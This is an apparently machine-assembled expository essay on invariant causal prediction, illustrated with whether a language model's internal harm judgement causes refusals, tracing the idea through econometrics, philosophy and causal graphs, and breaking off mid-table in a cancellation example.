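# Invariant prediction as a test of whether an internal variable causes behaviour

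## The question and the condition that tests it

Invariant prediction tests a causal claim by comparing data from different circumstances. If circumstances affect an outcome only through a particular variable, then among cases with the same value of that variable, the outcome should not depend on the circumstances. Statisticians developed the method for data such as gene measurements, but the reasoning also applies to a neural network, where the outcome is something the network produces and the suspected cause is a variable inside it.

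Take a language model that refuses 74% of the requests in one family of prompts, A, and 26% in another, B. One hypothesis is that the model's internal state separates harmful requests from harmless ones, in a form that later steps of the computation can use, and that the model refuses when this state marks a request as harmful. If this is right, family A has the higher refusal rate because it contains more harmful requests, and no other difference between the families affects the rate.

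Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three open models and found that the internal state at the end of the user's instruction grouped requests mainly by harmfulness, while the state a few symbols later, at the end of the whole prompt, grouped them mainly by whether the model refused. A judgement of harm is therefore distinct from refusal and could cause it. It is probably not the only cause, since the models also refused some requests whose internal state fell in the harmless group.

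A model might instead refuse more of family A because of its alarming words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took benign requests that models refused and replaced a single word with a synonym. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points. The figures of 74% and 26% fit both explanations, so we need a test that can distinguish between them.

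### The invariance condition

The behaviour, Y, is the output to explain, usually sorted into a few classes such as "refuses" and "complies". The environment, E, labels the circumstances in which the data arose. Here it is the prompt family, though *Against All Likelihood* (2026) also suggests the persona, discipline, framing or language in which someone asks a model a question. The candidate variable, Z, is the proposed cause of the behaviour. A candidate is called a predicate if it is a statement that is true or false of each case, such as "the model judges this request harmful". Z is then 1 where the statement is true and 0 where it is false.

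The invariance condition requires Y to be independent of E given Z, or in symbols

Y ⊥ E | Z, which means P(Y | Z, E) = P(Y | Z).

The condition means that someone who already knows the value of Z cannot predict Y any better by learning which environment a case came from. The environments may still differ in how often each value of Z occurs, and Y may remain uncertain given Z, provided the uncertainty is the same in every environment.

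Suppose that harmful requests make up 80% of family A and 20% of family B, and that the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of the others in both families. Suppose too that the model's judgement of harm is always right and that an investigator can read it without error (real readings contain errors, which can make even a true cause fail). The overall refusal rates follow by weighting:

Family A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

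Family B: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

With 1,000 requests in each family, the counts are these.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (Z = 1): refusals / requests | 720 / 800 = 90% | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| Not harmful (Z = 0): refusals / requests | 20 / 200 = 10% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| All requests | 740 / 1,000 = 74% | 260 / 1,000 = 26% |

The 48-point gap in the bottom row does not appear in either row above it. The difference between the families comes entirely from their mix of requests, so the predicate satisfies the condition.

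The relationship between alarming words and refusal differs between the two families. Suppose that, in both families, alarming words appear in 90% of harmful requests and 20% of the others, and have no influence of their own on refusal. Family A then has 760 requests with an alarming word, of which the model refuses 652, or 85.8%. Family B has 340, of which it refuses 178, or 52.4%. Among requests without an alarming word, the rates are 36.7% and 12.4%. Alarming words predict refusal quite well within each family, but the families' refusal rates still differ by about 33 points for requests with an alarming word and 24 points for requests without one. This is because a request with an alarming word is much more likely to be harmful if it comes from family A.

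Real models produce gaps at least as large as the invented one. In *DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, GPT-5.5 refused nearly every request when the framing was about manipulation and almost none when the framing cast it as a coach, on the same 80 claims. As a candidate variable, the content of the claim fails there about as badly as possible. More often the failure is partial. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of economic games and tested whether it still helped to predict models' choices once the payoffs were known. Adding labels for the wording raised the share of variance explained by 0.076 on average when models answered directly, and by 0.034 when they reasoned in writing first. Payoffs accounted for much of the effect, but some dependence on the wording remained, and the condition,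 taken strictly, permits none.

The condition concerns the whole distribution of Y. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that requiring only equal averages is strictly weaker. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two classes of behaviour, because the refusal rate then determines the distribution. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) compares environments only at values of the candidate for which both have data. If family A had contained only harmful requests and family B none, there would have been no such value, and the predicate would have passed without being tested.

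### Causal models and graphs

So far the condition is a statement about probabilities. A structural causal model connects it to causes. Such a model consists of one equation per variable, each giving that variable from its direct causes and a noise term, where the noise terms are independent of one another and stand for whatever the model leaves out. The refusal example needs two equations:

Z = f(E, U)

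Y = g(Z, V)

Let U and V be random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z is 1 when U is below 0.8 in family A, or below 0.2 in family B. The model refuses when V is below 0.9 if Z = 1, or below 0.1 if Z = 0. The condition holds because the environment appears in the equation for Z but not in the equation for Y. Once Z has a fixed value, Y depends only on V, which has nothing to do with the environment.

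A direct cause of Y, or parent, is a variable that appears in Y's equation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) stresses, whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the causal model includes. If we added a variable for an internal refusal signal between the judgement and the output, the judgement would become an indirect cause, even though the network had not changed.

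An intervention changes the equation or value of one variable and leaves the other equations as they were. In the encyclopedia's example, someone sets a gas grill's flame to low regardless of the knob and the igniter, and the meat still cooks according to the same equation. In the refusal example, an intervention might force Z to 1 for every request. The equation for Y stays the same, so the model would refuse 90% of requests in both families, including the harmless ones. This matches the refusal rate among requests where Z is naturally 1. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that setting all the direct causes of Y to certain values produces the same distribution of Y as observing them at those values, so long as the noise in Y's equation is independent of them.

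Environments resemble interventions that somebody else has carried out. An environment may fix a variable at a value or only shift its noise, and Peters and colleagues do not require the investigator to know which variables it affects. They do require that no environment changes the equation for Y itself. A prompt family whose prompts all open with an order never to refuse would probably break this rule and make the true cause fail the test, because the order could change how judgement leads to refusal.

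A causal graph draws an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes. The environment becomes a node of its own, and in the convention of *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) its arrows go into the variables whose equations differ between environments. The refusal example is

E → Z → Y.

In the graphs in *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022), no arrow points into the environment variable E. Sorting prompts into families by how the model answered them would violate this condition, because the behaviour would then be a cause of the environment label.

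The graph shows which variables can carry information about each other through the paths between them. A path is any route along the arrows, in either direction. Three arrangements of neighbouring variables determine whether a path is open.

- In a chain, E → Z → Y, information passes through the middle variable, and conditioning on it (comparing only cases with the same value of it) blocks the path.
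- In a fork, words ← subject → judgement, the subject of a request influences both its vocabulary and the model's judgement. The two ends correlate across all requests, and conditioning on the subject blocks the path.
- In a collider, subject → judgement ← tone, two arrows meet. The path is blocked to begin with, and conditioning on the middle variable opens it.

*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains colliders through common consequences. Someone who knows a consequence and one of its causes learns something about the other cause. For example, if the model has judged a request harmful even though the request's subject is innocent, the tone was probably hostile.

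*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) states the general rule, which also covers longer paths. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. If a set blocks every path between E and Y, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set. On a causal diagram, the invariance condition therefore becomes the question of whether conditioning on the candidate blocks every path from the environment to the behaviour.

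A variable can fail the condition even when it does cause the behaviour. Suppose a hostile tone, H, makes the model more likely to judge a request harmful and, by a separate route, more likely to refuse. Two paths then run from the environment to refusal, E → Z → Y and E → Z ← H → Y. Conditioning on the judgement, Z, blocks the first path but opens the second, where Z is a collider. For example, suppose dangerous subjects make up 80% of family A and 20% of family B, half the requests in each family have a hostile tone regardless of subject, and the model judges a request harmful if either feature is present. Among the requests it judges harmful, 56% are hostile in family A and 83% in family B. The model therefore refuses a larger share of these requests in family B, and the judgement fails the condition although it causes refusal. Conditioning on tone as well blocks the second path again,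 because tone is the middle of a fork. An investigator who never measured tone cannot do this, and H is then a hidden common cause.

### Why one environment cannot settle the matter

Within a single family, judgement and refusal may be correlated for several reasons. The judgement may cause the refusal, the refusal may come first and leave a trace that an investigator mistakes for a judgement, or something else may cause both. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate the third possibility in neural networks. Internal activations may predict refusal accurately because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

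More data from family A would not help, because no statistical test on that family alone could tell the two accounts apart. In the reversed account, the family affects refusal directly and refusal produces the apparent judgement (E → Y → Z). In family A, 720 of the 740 refusals (97%) have Z = 1, as do 80 of the 260 compliant answers (31%). A reversed equation that assigns Z = 1 at these rates reproduces every count in family A.

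Family B can distinguish the two accounts. It has 260 refusals and 740 compliant answers. Applied unchanged to this family, the reversed equation gives Z = 1 for about 253 of the refusals and 228 of the compliant answers, so the refusal rate among requests with Z = 1 would be 53%. The original account predicts 90%, which matches the table. Its prediction holds because the second environment changed another part of the system and left the refusal rate given Z unchanged, as the original account assumes.

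Peters and colleagues state the limitation formally. With only one environment, E never varies, so Y is trivially independent of E given any Z. Even the empty set passes, meaning that conditioning on nothing is enough, so their method identifies no cause. The test is also weak, though less so, when there are several environments that hardly differ. Passing shows very little if refusal rates were equal from the start, but it shows more if the candidate removes a gap of 48 points, because the candidate could easily have failed.

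Passing the test is evidence that a variable causes the behaviour, but it isn't proof, even when the gap is large. More than one set of variables can satisfy the condition. Patel proves that the direct causes still pass when they are combined with any variables that are not effects of the behaviour, and Mogensen and colleagues give a graph in which two sets with no variables in common both pass. The simplest problem is a variable that is perfectly correlated with the cause. If every harmful request in both families mentioned a weapon, and no harmless request did, then "the request mentions a weapon" would produce exactly the same table as "the model judges the request harmful". No analysis of those 2,000 requests could separate the two predicates. Separating them would require a third family, with harmless questions about museum swords or harmful ones about poison, or an intervention that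 changed the judgement without changing the words.

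## How stable relations became evidence of causation

Economists in the 1930s could fit equations closely to past prices, wages and output, but they could not tell which equations would still hold once the economy changed, and they could seldom run an experiment to find out. The invariance condition grew out of their attempts to say what must be true of an equation for it to hold after such a change.

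### Autonomous equations

In a 1938 memorandum, which Hendry and Morgan (1995) published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch praised Jan Tinbergen's statistical study of business cycles but denied that it tested theories of the business cycle. Tinbergen had assumed that a relation fitted to data is the same kind of relation as one in economic theory, and Frisch thought nobody had properly examined the connection.

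Trygve Haavelmo, Frisch's student and assistant (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*), developed the idea with the example of a car. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), he imagines a series of speed tests on a flat, dry road that yield an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. The relation is good enough for driving at a prescribed speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may break down as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo therefore says it has very little autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more, because they describe some parts of the car correctly whatever happens in the others.

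A simple model shows the source of the weakness. Suppose that pressure p on the throttle produces a force F = ap, and that at top speed v this force balances a resistance F = cv. Together, the two equations give v = (a/c)p, which is the relation the speed tests would find. Mud on the road changes c, so this relation fails, but F = ap still holds. Haavelmo calls a relation derived from several others confluent. It can never be more autonomous than the relations it comes from, because it depends on all of them.

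Haavelmo also defined degrees of autonomy. A relation is more autonomous the larger the share of the economy's plausible structures in which it holds. Mathematics alone isn't enough to identify the autonomous relations, because any system of equations implies infinitely many confluent equations that fit the same data. Finding the autonomous ones takes factual knowledge and intuition, and Haavelmo called it an art.

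Past data can mislead because a factor's potential influence differs from its factual influence. Potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. Factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular dataset comes from the factor. If a powerful factor stayed constant, its factual influence was zero, and an economist relying on the data would drop it from the equation. The equation would then fail when the factor changed. Similarly, a study of refusals conducted entirely in English would miss any effect of language. Haavelmo therefore distinguished autonomy from persistence, since a relation may persist for decades only because nothing has disturbed it.

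The historian John Aldrich placed autonomy at the centre of Frisch's concepts and noted in 1989 that economists had come to call it "structural invariance" (quoted in Juselius, 2012, *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR*). Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, connects the disappearance of the term "autonomy" from textbooks to their habit of treating a theoretical model as the correct structural model from the start, which leaves nothing to learn from testing for autonomy.

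Economists also disagreed about what should stay the same. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records a discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in the 1960s in which Haavelmo suggested that the link between an old economic regime and a new one might be a parameter β rather than the expected value of y given x. Herman Wold, a Swedish statistician, replied that the right-hand side of an equation such as y = βx could only be that expected value. Wold's reply holds when x is unrelated to the other causes of y. When a hidden common cause affects both x and y, β can stay fixed while the expected value changes, a possibility that later became important for statistical methods.

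### Changes of policy as tests

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), applied a similar concern to the models that economists used to advise governments. Lucas wrote such a model as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε for random shocks, and θ for parameters estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists kept θ fixed and entered different future values of x. But θ reflects the decisions of people who plan ahead, and their plans depend on the policy they expect. A new policy can therefore change θ itself. Better estimates of the old θ do not help, because the true value after the change may differ from the true value before it.

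Lucas's first example is consumption. Suppose that people spend a fraction k of the income they regard as permanent and take no account of temporary fluctuations. An economist who compares spending with current income then finds a slope of

k × Var(permanent) / [Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)],

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. If k is 0.9 and the variances are 4 and 1, the slope is 0.72. Now let the government introduce irregular one-off payments that raise the variance of temporary income to 4. The slope drops to 0.45, although people still spend 90% of their permanent income. A forecast based on the old slope would greatly overstate how much of the payments people spend. In Haavelmo's terms, the slope is confluent and k is more autonomous.

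Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts but denied that this supported the policy advice drawn from them. Forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations, adjusted them to recent errors and made little use of data from before 1947, which would be odd if the equations' parameters, θ, were constant. If θ drifts at random by a small amount in each period, forecasts for the next period can be accurate while uncertainty grows without limit as forecasts reach further ahead.

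The Lucas critique shows that an equation's parameters can change with policy, but whether those of a particular equation do is an empirical question. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined a concept for studying it, super-exogeneity, in *Exogeneity* (1983). Roughly, a variable x is super-exogenous for an equation predicting y if the equation's parameters stay the same when the process that generates x changes. One way to test this is to find the dates when the behaviour of x shifted and add an indicator for each date to the equation for y. If x is super-exogenous, the indicators should not improve the prediction. Super-exogeneity is very close to the invariance condition, with periods of history as the environments and x as the candidate variable. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* connects the concept to the Lucas critique and illustrates it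 with a small model of UK money demand.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl doubted that the definition was clear enough to use. In *Exogeneity Revisited*, Pearl (2010) recalls asking many econometricians how to tell whether a variable is super-exogenous, given a completely specified model. Some answered that the concept no longer played any role, and others that a proper answer would take volumes. He also shows that a common textbook criterion, which requires that the parameters of P(y | x) do not appear in P(x), depends on notation. Suppose X and Y are yes-or-no variables. If the data are described by the probabilities of the four combinations, the parameters always overlap, so no variable is ever exogenous. If the same data are described by P(X = 1) and the probability of Y at each value of X, the parameters never overlap, so every variable is exogenous.

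Pearl's remedy is to define super-exogeneity by an intervention:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

Here do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x. The equation requires the distribution of Y to be the same whether one sets X to x or observes that value. This definition does not depend on notation, and Pearl grants that Engle, Hendry and Richard had a sound intuition. However, observed data alone do not determine the left-hand side. The test with dated indicators avoids this difficulty, but it can detect only failures that some historical change has exposed.

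Kevin Hoover used historical changes to find the direction of causation. Suppose that money and prices are correlated, and that a reform changes how the central bank supplies money. If money causes prices, the distribution of prices given money should stay the same after the reform. If prices cause money, that distribution will generally change, but the distribution of prices on their own should stay the same. For a change on the price side, such as price controls, the same test applies with money and prices swapped. Hoover applied the method to the United States from 1950 to 1985 and concluded in 1991 that the balance of evidence favoured prices causing money. The inference requires a reliable account of which process each event disturbed, which Hoover took from institutional history. A large event such as a war may disturb both processes, in which case it can't show the direction of causation.

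### Invariance in philosophy

Economists had treated invariance as a property that useful relations should have, but the philosopher James Woodward made it part of what causation means. In a passage from *Making Things Happen* (2003), quoted in *Against All Likelihood*, he counts a generalisation as causal if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. An intervention on X, in his account, changes X so that any change in Y comes about only through the change in X. A barometer reading predicts storms, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one, so the relation between reading and storm is not causal. Invariance may also be limited and approximate. A spring stretches in proportion to its load only until the load damages it, but the relation is still causal below that point. A claim that a relation is invariant must therefore specify which changes it is invariant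 under.

Critics object that the definition is circular, because it explains causation by interventions and an intervention is a kind of cause. Woodward accepts that the account does not reduce causation to something non-causal, but denies that the circle is vicious. To decide whether moving a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention, one must know some causal facts, such as whether the hand affects the weather by another route, but one need not know whether the needle affects the weather, which is the question being tested. This reply works for testing causal claims, but it is little help to someone who starts with no causal knowledge.

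Robert Nozick's *Invariances* (2001) concerns facts in general rather than causes. For Nozick, an objective fact stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or of measuring procedure. *Against All Likelihood* illustrates this with special relativity, where an object's length depends on the observer's motion but the space-time interval between two events does not. Nozick argues that invariance explains three familiar marks of objectivity: people can reach an objective fact from different angles, they can agree on it, and it holds whatever they believe or want.

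The difficulty is the word "admissible", because someone who may choose the transformations freely can make almost anything, or nothing, look objective. Nozick replies that nobody can know the right transformations in advance. Scientists start from the invariances they notice, then use their list of facts to revise their list of transformations, and vice versa. This describes scientific practice well, but it means that no single test of invariance is final. Choosing environments raises the same difficulty, and the philosopher Federica Russo concluded in 2014 that social scientists have no "golden recipe" for choosing them.

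### Modules, regimes and mechanisms

Pearl turned Haavelmo's autonomy into a rule for calculating the effects of interventions. In a causal model without feedback, the joint distribution of all the variables is the product of each variable's distribution conditional on its direct causes. An intervention on one variable replaces only that variable's term in the product, a property called modularity. Autonomy came in degrees and was hard to measure, but modularity lets researchers work out exactly which parts of a model should stay the same after a given change.

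Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objected that many real systems are not modular. In a carburettor, the shape of one chamber helps to fix several relations, so an engineer cannot change one relation without changing others. Defenders of modularity reply that relations which nobody could change separately, even in principle, do not represent separate mechanisms. They add that a better model would include the chamber's shape as a variable. This reply preserves the principle, but investigators must still find variables for which modularity holds.

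Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez (2010) expressed the same stability without structural equations. They added a regime indicator, a variable that records whether data came from passive observation or from a particular intervention. It has no probability distribution of its own, because the investigator chooses or knows the regime. The assumption that a relation holds across regimes can then be written as a conditional independence, in which the outcome does not depend on the indicator given the relevant variables. The environment E in Y ⊥ E | Z has the same role as the indicator. Writing the assumption this way makes it precise, so data from several regimes can provide evidence against it.

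Bernhard Schölkopf and co-authors (2012) applied a related principle, the independence of mechanisms, to machine learning. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* that, under this principle, if X causes Y, then the distribution of the cause, P(x), and the mechanism, P(y | x), are independent. This means that knowing how often each value of the cause occurs gives no information about how the cause produces its effect, although X and Y can still be correlated. Schölkopf and co-authors inferred that extra examples of X without Y should not help a program learn to predict an effect from its cause, but might help it predict a cause from its effect.

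Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, add the assumption that when a distribution changes, only a few mechanisms are the source of the change. The two prompt families from the refusal example show how this helps to identify the causal direction. If we treat the judgement of harm as the cause of refusal, the families differ in only one number, the share of requests judged harmful. If we treat refusal as the cause, they differ in three: the overall refusal rate, the share of refusals with a judgement of harm, and the share of compliant answers with such a judgement. Under Goyal and Bengio's assumption, the first description is more likely to be causal because it requires fewer changes.

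### From invariance to causes

Most of these writers deduced from a causal model what should remain stable, whereas Peters and colleagues used observed stability to work out which causal models were possible. They acknowledged that the invariance of causal models was already well known, and presented its use for statistical inference as their contribution. Hoover had also reasoned from stability to causes, but his method required knowing which process each event had disturbed. The method of Peters and colleagues does not require this, and it also bounds the probability of naming a false cause.

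Invariant causal prediction works by elimination, because sets of variables other than the direct causes can also pass the test. If no environment changes the equation for Y, the full set of direct causes must pass, so a set that fails cannot be that full set. The method tests every set of candidate variables and reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

An example from yeast genetics shows one step of the argument. Peters and colleagues compared ordinary measurements of gene activity with measurements taken after experimenters had disabled other genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more in the second group, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. Among measurements with similar activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W therefore remained a plausible cause, although failing to detect a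 difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

### Trading invariance for robustness

Exact invariance is often too much to ask. Hidden common causes can destroy it, and the search for it can be very slow: Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters relaxed the requirement in *Anchor Regression* (2021). Their method uses a variable A, the anchor, which may be a label for the environment. It splits the errors of a linear prediction into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, and chooses the coefficients that minimise

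mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the part that A predicts.

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. As γ grows, the method allows less dependence of the errors on the environment. The resulting fit provably minimises the worst-case error over a bounded set of future shifts, up to √γ times as strong as those in the data.

Suppose two environments are equally common, and A is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Let H be a hidden common cause with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to A, and let X = A + H and Y = X + H. The effect of X on Y is 1 in both environments, but the expected value of Y given X differs between them, so X fails the invariance condition. Haavelmo's distinction between the parameter and the expected value therefore matters here. If we predict Y as bX, the error is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H. If we then choose b to minimise the mean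 squared error, with the A term's contribution weighted by γ, we get b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ).

| Coefficient b | Mean squared error, shifts as in the data | Mean squared error, shifts three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (least squares, γ = 1) | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1.1 (anchor regression, γ = 9) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 (the causal effect) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Least squares predicts best when conditions stay the same and worst when the shifts triple. The causal coefficient has the same error however large the shifts become. Anchor regression is less accurate than least squares under the original conditions, but its error grows more slowly as the shifts get larger. In this example it has a lower error than the causal coefficient until the shifts are about 4.4 times as large as those in the data. It protects only against the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in the data, and its coefficient of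 1.1 is a compromise for prediction, not an estimate of the effect of X.

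## What passing and failing show

A true cause can fail the invariance condition, and a variable that causes nothing can pass it. We can therefore conclude little from a result until we know which causal structures could have produced it. For now, we set sampling error aside by assuming unlimited data and consider only which independences hold.

### Why the direct causes pass

Let X stand for all the direct causes of Y taken together. The equation for Y is then Y = g(X, V), where V is noise. The proof needs two assumptions: no environment changes the function g or the distribution of V, and V is independent of X within every environment. A hidden common cause of X and Y would violate the second assumption, because it would be part of V and also correlated with X. For any value x and any environment e,

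P(Y = y | X = x, E = e) = P(g(x, V) = y | X = x, E = e) = P(g(x, V) = y).

The first step puts x into the equation. The second step drops the conditions, because V does not depend on X within an environment and has the same distribution in all of them. The right-hand side does not depend on e, so the direct causes satisfy the invariance condition.

The proof doesn't use the other equations, so an environment may change any of them, including which of the other variables cause which, as Peters and colleagues point out. Invariance also holds when Y has hidden causes, provided that no environment changes them and they are unrelated to the measured direct causes, since they then behave like any other noise. But X must include every direct cause that the environments affect. If tone and judgement both cause refusal and we condition on judgement alone, tone becomes part of the noise, so the noise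 changes whenever the families differ in tone.

### Which sets pass in small graphs

The converse does not hold, because other sets can pass too. In the graph of the refusal example,

E → Z → Y,

{Z} passes and the empty set fails.

A cause further upstream can do just as well. In the graph

E → A → P → Y,

let A be the subject of the request and P the model's judgement of harm. Conditioning on either variable blocks the path, so {A}, {P} and {A, P} all pass. "The request concerns a dangerous subject" then does as well as "the model judges the request harmful", although the subject affects refusal only through the judgement. To separate them, an investigator needs a family that changes the judgement by another route, perhaps by presenting the same subjects as fiction. This adds an arrow E → P. Conditioning on A now leaves the path E → P → Y open, so {A} fails while {P} still passes.

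Adding an irrelevant variable to the cause does not change whether the set passes. Suppose that prompts in family A are longer, but that length has no effect on refusal. Length fails alone but passes together with the judgement, because only the judgement affects refusal. Patel ran simulations with eight candidate variables, three of which were direct causes of Y. When one variable that was not an effect of Y was added to the three causes, the test accepted between 92% and 100% of the resulting sets. A variable's membership of a passing set is therefore very weak evidence about that variable.

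Effects of Y are more complicated. Let D record whether the user complains about the answer, and suppose that users in family B are more patient:

E → Z → Y → D ← E.

Users complain about 90% of refusals in family A and 50% in family B, and about 10% of compliant answers in both. Suppose each family has 100 requests judged harmful, of which the model refuses 90 and complies with 10, as before. In family A, 9 refusals and 9 compliant answers draw no complaint, so the refusal rate among requests without complaints is 50%. In family B, 45 refusals and 9 compliant answers draw no complaint, so the rate is 83%. The set {Z, D} therefore fails, although Z alone passes. The environment and the behaviour both affect D, which makes D a collider, and conditioning on it opens a path between them.

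If users in both families complain at the family A rates, the arrow E → D disappears. The refusal rate among harmful requests without a complaint is then 50% in both families, and {Z, D} passes. An effect can therefore pass alongside the cause when the environment does not directly influence it. {D} alone fails here, because conditioning on complaints leaves the path E → Z → Y open.

An exact copy of Y passes in any graph. If D = Y, then every case with D = 1 has Y = 1 in every environment, so knowing the environment doesn't help predict Y. The copy passes even if the environment acts on Y directly and no cause passes. Near-copies come close to passing. Suppose D matches the output 99% of the time in both families, and the overall refusal rates are still 74% in family A and 26% in family B. Among cases with D = 1, the model refuses 99.6% in A and 97.2% in B. A small sample could easily miss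 that difference, so D could pass even though it explains nothing about why the model refuses.

### What one variable's pass can prove

Under some further assumptions, a pass by a single variable does establish that it is a cause. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) proves this in a general form, building on an algorithm that Cooper published in 1997. Suppose that Z is correlated with both the environment and the behaviour, that Z does not influence which environment a case belongs to, and that Y ⊥ E | Z. Suppose also that the distribution is faithful to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph blocks every path between them, and never through a numerical coincidence. Then Z causes Y, the two have no hidden common cause, and

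P(Y | do(Z = z)) = P(Y | Z = z).

Z is correlated with E and does not cause it, so either E causes Z or something else causes both. In either case, an arrow points into Z. If Y caused Z, or if a hidden variable caused both Y and Z, a second arrow would point into Z. Z would then be a collider, and conditioning on it would open the path from E to Y instead of blocking it. Since conditioning on Z made E and Y independent, the only remaining explanation for the link between Z and Y is that Z causes Y.

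This is a strong conclusion, because it predicts the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. But it does not show that Z is still a direct cause when other variables are added to the model. *Boosting Local Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Expression Data* (2019) notes that the effect it finds may be indirect, which is consistent with the example where both the subject and the judgement passed.

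Faithfulness is the assumption most likely to fail. It rules out exact copies of Y and perfect proxies for the cause, such as the mention of a weapon in the earlier example. Both pass the test because one variable determines the value of another, whatever the causal relation between them. Such deterministic relations are common inside a neural network, where each layer computes its values from the one before.

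The theorem also requires data free of selection bias, as does the version in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022). In the complaint example, suppose a company keeps only the conversations that drew no complaint, and users in family B are again more patient. An analyst who doesn't know about the complaints then finds refusal rates of 50% and 83% in the two families among requests judged harmful. The true cause fails the test because the company had already conditioned on complaints, which are an effect of the behaviour.

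### How a true cause fails

A hidden common cause can do the same damage in a complete dataset. The earlier example of hostile tone has this graph:

E → subject → judgement → refusal, with judgement ← tone → refusal.

If nobody measures tone, {judgement} fails because the judgement is a collider. But {subject} and {subject, judgement} both pass, because the subject blocks every path out of E. The subject is the only variable common to the passing sets. An investigator who reported this intersection as the set of direct causes would name an indirect cause and omit the judgement, which is a direct cause. Peters and colleagues describe an example with the same pattern.

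This mistake is limited, because Peters and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, the intersection contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, even when there are hidden common causes. If a passing set contains variables that do not cause Y, at least one of them, W, has no effect on any other member of the set. Removing W could open only a path on which W was not a collider, so at least one arrow on the path leads out of W. In that direction, the arrows cannot all point forward to Y, because W does not cause Y, or to E, because nothing in the graph causes E. The path must therefore contain a collider downstream of W. Neither that collider nor any of its descendants is in the set, because W affects no other member, so the path stays blocked. Repeating this step removes every variable that does not cause Y and leaves a smaller set that still passes.

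*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* extends this guarantee to systems with feedback. The argument also shows that, in a faithful distribution, a set containing only an effect of Y can pass only if the empty set also passes.

Some hidden common causes can be overcome by changing the test. In the numerical example of anchor regression, the equations were X = A + H and Y = X + H, where A differed between environments and H was hidden. X fails the invariance condition. However, Peters and colleagues also propose asking whether some coefficient b gives Y − bX the same distribution in every environment. Here

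Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H,

which still contains A unless b = 1. The only coefficient that passes is the true causal effect. This works because H is unrelated to the environment and because the effect of X adds to that of H. It requires a harder search than the ordinary test, since regression no longer supplies the right value of b. It also does not carry over easily to a behaviour such as refusal, where there is no quantity from which to subtract the effect of a judgement.

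A true cause also fails the test when the environment acts on Y directly, as in the earlier case of a family whose prompts all open with an order never to refuse. The graph then has an arrow E → Y, which conditioning cannot block because no variable lies on it. Every set of candidates therefore fails unless it contains something like a copy of Y. It is useful to learn that every set fails, because this suggests that the list of candidates lacks something through which the environment acts.

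In this case, if the list includes an exact copy, D, then every passing set contains D, so the intersection is {D} and the procedure wrongly returns an effect as the sole cause. This does not contradict the guarantee about causes, because the guarantee assumes faithfulness, which a copy violates.

When only a few environments might act on Y, Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement. The investigator sets a limit, v, on the number of such environments, and a set passes if its relationship with Y is the same in all but at most v environments. With ten prompt families and v = 1, one family containing an overriding instruction would no longer make the judgement fail. With only two families, the requirement is useless because leaving one out leaves nothing to compare.

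### When the empty set passes by cancellation

If the empty set passes, Y has the same distribution in every environment. The obvious reading is that the environments do not affect Y. Peters and colleagues give a counterexample in which two of the three environments do intervene on its direct causes. The ordinary equations are

X₂ = ε₂

X₃ = −X₂ + ε₃

Y = X₂ + X₃ + ε_Y,

where ε₂ and ε₃ have the same distribution, with mean 0. One experiment then holds X₂ at 0, and another holds X₃ at 0.

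| Environment | X₂ | X₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | ε₂ | −ε₂ + ε₃ | ε₃ + ε_Y |
| X₂ held at 0 | 0 | ε₃ | ε₃ + ε_Y |
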